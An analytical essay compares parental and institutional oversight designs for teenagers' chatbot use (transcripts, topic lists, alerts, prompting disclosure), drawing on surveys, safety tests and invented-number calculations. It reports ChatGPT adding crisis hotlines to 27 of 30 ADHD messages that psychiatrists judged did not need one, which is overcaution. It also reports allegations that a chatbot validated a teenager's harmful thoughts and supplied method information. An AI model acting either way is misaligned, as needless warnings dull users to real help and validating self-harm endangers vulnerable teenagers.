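Suppose 100,000 teenagers have linked accounts, and 500 of them are in serious danger in a given month. If software flags 80% of those in danger and only 1% of the rest, it finds 400 teenagers who need help, misses 100, and flags 995 who are safe. Without review, 71% of the alerts would be false.

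Suppose reviewers dismiss 80% of the false alarms but also 10% of the real cases. Parents would get 559 alerts, of which 199, or 36%, would be false. The number of teenagers in danger whose parents get no alert would rise from 100 to 140. Review also takes time, which makes it harder to keep a promise to warn parents within an hour.

A false alarm can frighten a father and make him take the next alert less seriously. If his daughter asked about self-harm for a friend and then had to convince him that she was well, she may not ask again. ChatGPT's own replies carry a similar risk. The psychiatrists judged that none of 30 test messages about ADHD needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT offered one in reply to 27 of them. A teenager who sees hotline numbers that often may stop reading them.

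ChatGPT does not always direct teenagers to help, which makes missed alerts matter more. The institute sent it 201 messages that the institute's advisers thought required a crisis resource. After the teenage version launched, 94% of the replies encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult, up from 87%. But the share naming a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and about a quarter pointed to no hotline, professional or medical resource. OpenAI told Fried that its own, larger data showed users under 18 seeing hotline resources more often in the same period. Both results can be true, because the institute sent a fixed set of messages while OpenAI counted what all its young users saw.

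Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the real error rates. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* asked how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts took and how often the system failed to send them. By October, OpenAI had not published the data on individual safety features that would answer these questions. Even with that data, OpenAI could count the alerts that parents called mistaken more easily than the dangers that nobody reported. The testers' messages cannot show how often the system misses teenagers who hide what they mean, because every fictional teenager in the test disclosed a crisis openly.

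### The company as overseer

The software that warns parents also lets the company monitor its users. An adult's conversation can go to a reviewer and then to the police, even if their account isn't linked to another account or managed by an employer.

*'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and a team of human reviewers assessed them and reported them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home, and prosecutors charged her under a Florida law against written threats of mass shootings. The sheriff said she later explained that she used AI like a "diary".

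If she meant that, she was very wrong about who could see her messages, since no software scans a diary for threats. But her case doesn't show whether she would have written anything different if she had known, or whether she intended to do what she wrote. Anthropic had not commented publicly.

Anthropic's privacy policy lets it share personal data with law enforcement on its own initiative if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. A separate policy covers government requests for user data, which may be legally binding. Software that looks for threats may miss a user who avoids obvious ones, but the police could still obtain that user's conversations with a warrant in an unrelated investigation.

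When OpenAI bans a teenager's linked account over a threat and notifies his parents, it may also report the threat to the police if it is serious and imminent. When it launched parental controls in 2025, OpenAI was still working out when to call the emergency services if it could not reach a parent. A teenager who is willing to let his mother get a warning may therefore not realize that the police or emergency services might get one too.

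Private lawsuits can also give people outside the company access to users' chats. In the copyright case that had forced OpenAI to keep deleted chats, a judge ordered the company in November 2025 to give the other side 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The users who wrote them were not parties to the case. Removing names makes users harder to identify, but someone who has described an unusual job, illness and family in one conversation may still be recognisable.

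### Old chats and a new owner

In all these cases, the company that stored the conversation either decided who could see it or had to obey someone else's demand for it. A sale can put stored conversations in the hands of a different company. If a court approves the sale of Character.AI after its bankruptcy, the buyer will get adult users' chat histories along with the platform.

Suppose that in 2024 a woman told a Character.AI character about an affair. She might have considered whether the company's staff could read the conversation, and decided they had no reason to. She could not have considered a future buyer, because nobody knew there would be one. When the sale happens two years later, it is too late for her to choose milder words or tell a friend instead. She may be able to delete her account if she hears about the sale in time, but she may have forgotten the conversation or want to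 keep it.

After the transfer, the buyer may never read what she wrote, and users who still talk to their characters may prefer a sale to losing years of conversation. But she trusted a particular company, and the buyer may have different staff and security and may value the chats differently.

Excluding users under 18 protects some of those least able to foresee a sale. But if the exclusion goes by age at the time of the sale, it would not cover what a 19-year-old had confided to a character at 16. It would also miss a 15-year-old who had registered as an adult.

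## Judging the designs by what overseers learn and what users lose

The family studies found that parents' knowledge came mainly from what their children chose to tell them. A parent who can read every line of a child's conversations may therefore not learn more than one who gets an occasional warning, because the child might write different things under each design. A fair comparison has to count both what a design shows the parent and what it discourages the child from writing or saying.

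### Which family practice each design resembles

Reading a transcript is neither solicitation nor disclosure, because the parent asks the child nothing and the child tells the parent nothing. In *The Role of Self-Disclosure and Secrecy in Adolescent–Parent Relationships*, Finkenauer, Frijns and Akkuş define self-disclosure as an intentional act that both people know has happened. A boy who writes to a chatbot about his drinking means to tell the chatbot. If his father reads the conversation that night, the boy has not told him anything and may not realise that his father knows.

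Parental control comes closer to transcript access, since parents may insist that a child use only an account they can open. But the rules in the family studies require the child to tell her parents things, such as where she is going, and she still decides how much to say. With a transcript, her parents read what she wrote for another purpose.

Letting adults read transcripts of a child's chats is most like snooping, unless the child has agreed to it. *An Exploratory Study Into the Negotiation of Cyber-Security Within the Family Home* quotes a mother who checked her 13-year-old son's phone openly, as a condition of his having it. Another mother read her 12-year-old daughter's phone while the girl slept, without her knowledge. Khanmigo is more like the first arrangement, because Khan Academy tells children that adults can see their chats. But a child who knows about the transcript hasn't necessarily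 agreed to it, and a pupil who has to use Khanmigo for homework may have had no say.

A topic list leads to ordinary solicitation, since parents learn almost nothing from a word such as "Relationships" until they ask their child about it. The child can still decide what to say, but may resent the question more if he knows the list prompted it.

Alerts resemble a phone call from a worried teacher or a friend's mother. Someone outside the family decides that the parents need to know something and tells them, though they didn't ask that day. *Parental Digital Tracking of Adolescents' School Performance, Location, and Finances* notes that researchers have recognised that parents also learn things passively, such as from other parents, but have paid more attention to parents' questions and rules and to what adolescents disclose. The family studies therefore offer less guidance on alerts than on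 the other designs.

The same article contrasts monitoring through conversation with monitoring through data, such as phone locations and school portals. A phone records its location regardless of what the child wants her parents to think. A chat log also looks like data, but it contains only what she chose to type, so she controls what her parents learn, as she does in conversation.

### Encouraging the user to tell someone

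In a fourth design, the AI system encourages the user to tell someone or asks permission to pass something on. Only this design, of the four, aims at voluntary disclosure.

Many young people who confide in chatbots have told nobody about it. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*. About 19% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63% of those had not told anyone. AJMC (2026), a medical news service, reports that 28% had told friends and 16% a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or doctor. AJMC appears to present these as shares of those who told someone, but they make more sense as shares of all the young people who had sought advice. Otherwise, more than half of those who told someone would have told neither a friend nor a trusted adult.

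Parents seem to want chatbots to refer children with serious problems to a person. Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18. Many wanted a chatbot to send a child in distress to a parent or a trusted older sibling. Some also suggested helplines or school counsellors, because they recognised that some children would not want to approach their parents.

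OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature for adults encourages users to reach out to a person they have chosen and can also alert that person. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), when software detects a possible serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, encourages the user to get in touch first, and suggests ways to start the conversation. Reviewers then decide whether to send a notice. The user has agreed to this arrangement in advance but does not approve each notice. The announcement gives no figures on how many users reach out themselves.

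*Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (Lee, 2021) describes the closest thing to a trial of asking users' permission to share what they have said, though it predates the current generation of chatbots. For four weeks, 47 university students in Japan talked daily with a largely scripted chatbot. It asked about their day and, every other day, about sensitive subjects such as family, money and depression. After three weeks, it introduced a psychiatrist, Dr Yamamoto, whom the students never met. Each day it then showed them a few of their earlier answers and asked whether they would share each one with him. They could edit an answer first or refuse without penalty.

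The students shared between 91% and 93% of their answers, depending on which of three versions of the chatbot they used. Some removed the most personal parts. One student had told the chatbot that his professor threatened him over his marks, and that the pressure had exhausted him. The doctor learned only that the student had experienced academic harassment, reported it and received advice. This is adjustment because the doctor could still tell what the problem was, though he would not have known how badly it had affected the student.

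How much the students cut seemed to depend on their relationship with the chatbot. Students whose chatbot revealed nothing about itself removed material from 19% of their answers, compared with 6% for those whose chatbot told them a lot about its supposed feelings and experiences. The second group also trusted the doctor more, at 6.1 out of 7 compared with 5.0. That trust may have been misplaced, since it rested partly on an invented life story in which the chatbot praised the doctor.

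Students were not noticeably more guarded after the request. Their diary entries were about as personal in the fourth week as in the third, but each group had only 15 or 16 people, so the study could have missed a moderate drop. Six of the 16 students with the most talkative chatbot were surprised when it asked. One said she felt offended at first because she had told it "a lot of secrets", believing that nobody else was involved.

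Lee's students were paid adults without urgent mental health problems, and they knew from the start that researchers would see their conversations. Some shared their answers because they trusted the research team. A teenager has more to fear from her mother than these students had from a psychiatrist they would never meet. Several students removed criticism of parents or friends, which a teenager would have more reason to hide from a parent. The study also had no group whose answers went to the doctor without permission, so it can't show whether asking permission works better than sending an alert.

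Current chatbots readily suggest that users get help, but differ in what they do if the user refuses. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts and then turned down each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. In 99.7% of the conversations, the chatbot recommended a person or service in its first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help at the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always continued to the tenth. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner.

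A chatbot can repeat a suggestion without helping the user act on it. Only 2% of the replies that urged users to seek outside help included a question about what was stopping them. If a girl says she does not want to tell anyone, the obstacle may be that her mother shouts. The chatbot could help her plan a conversation with an aunt instead, but only if it finds out about the shouting.

Chatbots that gave up sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support. The Claude models still asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply, so giving up sooner did not necessarily mean ignoring the danger. Nepal and colleagues say it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. Their simulated user had no age or history, and they tested the models without the extra instructions and safety software that consumer apps may add. A script also cannot show whether a real person would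 eventually have told someone.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose that 100 teenagers are in serious danger, and that each would tell a chatbot about it if nobody else could see the conversation. Three quantities then determine how many of their parents find out:

- *d* is the share who conceal the danger or leave the service because of the monitoring.
- *s* is the share of the remaining dangerous conversations that the product brings to the parent's attention.
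- *v* is the chance that a child tells the parent anyway.

Chance that the parent learns = 1 - (1 - (1 - d) × s) × (1 - v)

The product reveals the danger with probability (1 - d) × s. The parent stays unaware only if the product does not reveal it and the child says nothing, so the formula multiplies the chances of those two events and subtracts the result from 1. This assumes the two events are independent, meaning a child whose danger the product misses is as likely to tell a parent as any other child.

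All the inputs in this table are invented.

| | Transcripts | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Share who conceal or leave (d) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Share of remaining conversations shown to the parent (s) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Cases the product reveals, out of 100 | 40 | 36 |
| Chance that the child tells the parent (v) | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Cases the parent learns of by either route | 49 | 55 |
| Children who conceal or leave and do not tell the parent | About 43 | 7 |

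Transcripts reveal more cases than alerts do, even though half the children hide or leave. The *s* for transcripts is below 1 because parents may not read everything or may miss a sign. But parents learn of more cases under alerts once the calculation includes what children say themselves. The difference is larger in the last row, where about 43 children under transcripts have stopped confiding in the monitored chatbot without telling their parents, compared with seven under alerts.

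No study has measured *v* under either design. The 16% in the American survey who had told a trusted adult about using a chatbot for mental health advice is a rough guide, but telling a teacher about a chatbot is different from telling a parent about a danger. *I still haven't found what I'm looking for* somewhat supports the assumption that transcripts lower *v*, since parents reported knowing less a year after their children felt more invaded. The comparison between the designs depends heavily on this assumption. If *v* were 0.15 under both, parents would learn of 49 cases with transcripts and 46 with alerts. Alerts would inform parents of more cases than transcripts only if they raised *v* above about 0.20.

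The result also depends on how reliable the alerts are. The next table changes only *s* for alerts, keeping *d* at 0.1 and *v* at 0.30.

| Share of remaining conversations that trigger an alert (s) | Cases the alerts reveal | Cases the parent learns of by either route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 43 |
| 0.4 | 36 | 55 |
| 0.8 | 72 | 80 |

With these inputs, alerts beat transcripts only if they catch at least 30% of the dangerous conversations that remain. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether ChatGPT's alerts catch that many, and the disputed tests on new accounts triggered no alerts. Unreliable alerts could also lower *v*, because a mother who trusts the system may ask fewer questions and her daughter may assume that her mother already knows. If alerts catch 10% of the remaining conversations and *v* falls to 0.15, parents learn of just 23 cases.

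The assumption that the two routes are independent is probably wrong too. A girl who hides her self-harm from a monitored chatbot is likely to hide it from her mother as well, so both routes may reveal the same children. If they overlapped as much as possible, parents would learn of 40 cases under transcripts and 36 under alerts, so transcripts would again reveal more. If they didn't overlap at all, the figures would be 55 and 66. The calculation shows that counting the conversations a parent can see is not enough to rank the designs, but because the result depends on the overlap, it can't show that alerts are better.

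A chatbot that only encourages disclosure shows the parent nothing, so *s* is 0 in the formula and the parent learns only if the child speaks. It would have to persuade 49 of the 100 children to speak in order to match the transcripts in the first table, or 55 to match the alerts.

### How far the comparison with families holds

The family studies are about what adolescents tell their parents, but a chatbot is more like a friend they confide in. Finkenauer and colleagues distinguish shared secrets, which adolescents have told at least one person, from private secrets, which they have told no one. In a large sample of 12- to 19-year-olds, most had shared secrets and about a third had a private one. More had confided in best friends (67%) than in mothers (27%) or fathers (17%).

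Secrets that adolescents kept to themselves were associated with later loneliness, depressed mood and delinquency, while secrets they shared were not. Finkenauer and colleagues suggest that telling a friend can be a way for adolescents to explore what telling their parents would be like. A girl might use a chatbot for the same purpose, writing about her self-harm tonight and telling her mother next week. If her mother reads the chat first, the girl loses the chance to decide when and how to tell her.

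It is unknown whether telling a secret to a chatbot has the same benefits as telling a person. A chatbot is available at any hour and won't spread the secret at school, but it can't accompany someone to an appointment. Speaking of Suicide (2025), a website about suicide prevention, argues that confiding in a chatbot is better than being alone with suicidal thoughts, provided the chatbot gives healthy responses and never encourages suicide. Psychiatric News' *One in five adolescents uses chatbots for mental health advice* reports the view of the American survey's researchers that asking a chatbot may spare young people the stigma of telling someone, but poses risks if no clinician or trusted adult knows about it.

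A chat log also resembles a diary, since people may write in it to find out what they think. A teenager who types that she hates her father may no longer believe it by the end of the conversation, but if her father read the log, he would take it as something she had said about him. Unlike a diary, though, a chatbot answers, and parents have good reason to care about what it tells their child. Most of the parents Driscoll and colleagues interviewed worried that the chatbot misunderstood what a child really needed. In one of the study's examples, a child asks to climb on the roof to see the stars better, and it is unclear whether the child understands the danger.

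That is a reason to inspect the chatbot, which parents can do without reading their child's conversations. They can ask it such questions themselves or rely on organisations that test it. Neither method would catch every bad reply, because a chatbot may respond differently after weeks of conversation with a particular child.

The effect of an alert also depends on how well the parent and teenager get on. *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* found that within families, increases in parents' questions went with increases in what adolescents told them, and vice versa. An alert that leads a parent to ask a gentle question could start such a cycle. But according to *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing*, parents' questions can make outcomes worse for adolescents who already get on badly with their parents. In those families, the same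 alert might lead to an interrogation, and the teenager may have turned to the chatbot to avoid such conversations.

The comparison is much weaker for employers and AI companies. Finkenauer and colleagues describe parents and children as having a communal relationship, in which people respond to each other's needs without expecting anything in return. They contrast this with an exchange relationship, such as the one between a customer and a mechanic. Work is largely an exchange relationship. An employer can reasonably require staff to report a data leak, but an employee who keeps her divorce to herself isn't withholding anything her manager should know. An employer therefore can't justify reading private conversations by citing the benefits of openness in families.

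A reviewer at an AI company is a stranger, which some users may find easier to accept. Unlike a parent, though, a reviewer cannot notice at breakfast that a girl seems better, or apologise to her after a false alarm. The company can only message someone who knows her or call the authorities. Teachers are somewhere in between, depending on how long they have known the pupil.

### The case for full transcripts

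The best argument for transcripts is that parents may recognise a danger that software misses. If a girl writes that she will "see Maya soon", her mother may be the only reader who knows that Maya is dead. The mother has to see the sentence itself to recognise the danger. A topic list would show her only the word "Friendship", and software that missed the danger would not send an alert. One parent told Driscoll and colleagues that the full conversation would show "where my child is coming from and what they're thinking".

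Parents also know that children have died after conversations no adult in the family had seen. Driscoll and colleagues cite an American lawsuit alleging that Character.AI caused a wrongful death, and a court filing suggesting that ChatGPT validated a teenager's harmful thoughts and supplied information about methods before the teenager died by suicide. These are allegations, but in a case like this, a parent who had read the conversation might have had time to act, and a daughter's anger or a few months of silence is much less serious than a death.

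Of the 24 parents in the study, 20 wanted alerts, 13 wanted to be able to read full transcripts, and 8 wanted summaries. Parents of younger children were especially likely to want transcripts. Many parents wanted more than one of these, often transcripts to complement alerts. The study doesn't show what would work. The parents were reacting to single exchanges written by a language model, and the researchers did not interview any children.

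The case for transcripts is strong for young children. A seven-year-old is less likely to have a second account or her own phone, and may expect her parents to be involved in most of what she does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only 5% of such children conceal or leave under either design, and that 30% would tell a parent anyway. With *s* unchanged, parents would learn of 83 cases in 100 with transcripts and 57 with alerts. The advantage of transcripts shrinks as children get better at hiding things and come to see more of their lives as private.

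Some adolescents may want more oversight than they get. In *Do Parents Meet Adolescents' Monitoring Standards*, a survey of 519 adolescents aged 12 to 17, between 5.5% and 25.8% thought their parents should monitor them more, depending on the area, such as phones, health or money. Between 8.5% and 23.8% wanted less monitoring. Those who wanted more also told their parents less and took more risks. But they may have wanted their parents to take an interest in them rather than read their messages.

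The deaths are a reason for some kind of oversight, but they do not show which design is best, because the parents could not see the conversations at all. The teenagers wrote what they did believing that nobody at home would read it. If every parent could read every conversation, another teenager in the same state might write less, and the transcript might lack the warnings that would have saved these teenagers if their parents had seen them.

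An acute danger can still justify reading a child's conversations. If a girl has disappeared and left a worrying note, her mother should read them, even if the girl is less candid with the chatbot afterwards. Everyday access is harder to justify on the same grounds. Driscoll and colleagues propose making children's conversations private by default, and letting parents see more for a stated purpose and a limited time. The child would know about the change, and access would shrink again once the concern had passed. A family could agree on this before anything goes wrong. A teenager might not believe that her parents would keep to the agreement, and nobody appears to have tested this with a chatbot.

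### Deterrence, detection and support

Monitoring can prevent bad behaviour even when parents learn nothing from it. Pelham, Tapert and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Parental Monitoring Reduce Adolescent Substance Use*, surveyed 4,503 Americans aged 11 to 15 about alcohol and other drugs. Parents who monitored more were no more likely to know when their child had used a substance. But some respondents recalled times when they had planned to use a substance, or had the chance to, and didn't because their parents got in the way or would have found out. If they had gone ahead every time, 1.4 times as many respondents would have used substances.

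Parents may have kept about two in seven potential substance users from starting. That is probably an upper limit, because some of those teenagers would have changed their minds anyway. The teenagers were also explaining their own past decisions, which people don't always do accurately. Parents were still poorly informed, as only 31% of the teenagers who had used substances said their parents knew, according to PsyPost's *Parental monitoring deters teen substance use*.

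If chatbots are similar, visible transcripts suit a school that wants fewer ready-made essays or an employer that wants client records kept out of prompts. They may work even if nobody reads them, as long as users believe someone might. The transcripts are unlikely to reveal which pupils cheat, since those who still want to can do it at home.

Distress is different, because a girl who is afraid to write about self-harm may still be harming herself. For teenagers, alerts are more likely than transcripts to detect danger without discouraging those at risk from writing about it, but only if the alerts are reliable and reach someone who responds well. For young children, whose candour depends less on privacy, transcripts probably reveal more danger than alerts do.

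Support depends less on the overseer. A teenager may get useful help from a conversation that no adult sees, and lose it if she stops writing. A chatbot that helps her tell someone could keep that benefit and add a person who can do more. It would fail teenagers who refuse every suggestion, some of whom may be in the most danger, so an alert is a sensible fallback. OpenAI already combines both approaches for adults who choose a trusted contact. Teenagers with linked accounts can't choose who gets the alert, although a girl who fears her mother might accept one sent to her aunt.

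A school with several aims can use a different design for each. It could let teachers read conversations with a homework tutor and offer a separate chatbot for personal problems, with alerts to the school counsellor. Pupils would have to know which was which. Some would still write to the homework tutor about personal problems late at night, when teachers may not be reading, so it would need alerts too.

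### Where users go instead

The calculation gives equal weight to everyone who conceals something or leaves, but some of them may be better off, such as a girl who talks to the school nurse instead. Another girl may tell nobody, or may tell a friend. Telling a friend at least shares the secret, but the friend may also be 15 and have no idea what to do.

Other users may move to a worse chatbot. Brewster and colleagues tested how chatbots responded to simulated teenagers in crisis, including some with suicidal thoughts and one who had been sexually assaulted. According to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, companion chatbots did worse than general ones on all five measures, including empathy and recognising when a teenager needed a human professional. General chatbots still failed to suggest suitable resources, such as helplines, in about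 a quarter of conversations. The researchers did not compare the chatbots with real clinicians, and companies may have changed the chatbots since.

Suppose monitoring drives 50 teenagers away from a general chatbot. Their parents will see the same gap in the transcripts wherever the teenagers go instead. If 40 of them go to a nurse or a parent, most of the group will have better support. If 40 go to a companion app, they may get worse advice and trigger no alert. A school that introduces transcripts could make the first outcome more likely by telling pupils, in the notice that announces the change, which adult they can talk to in private and when that person is available.
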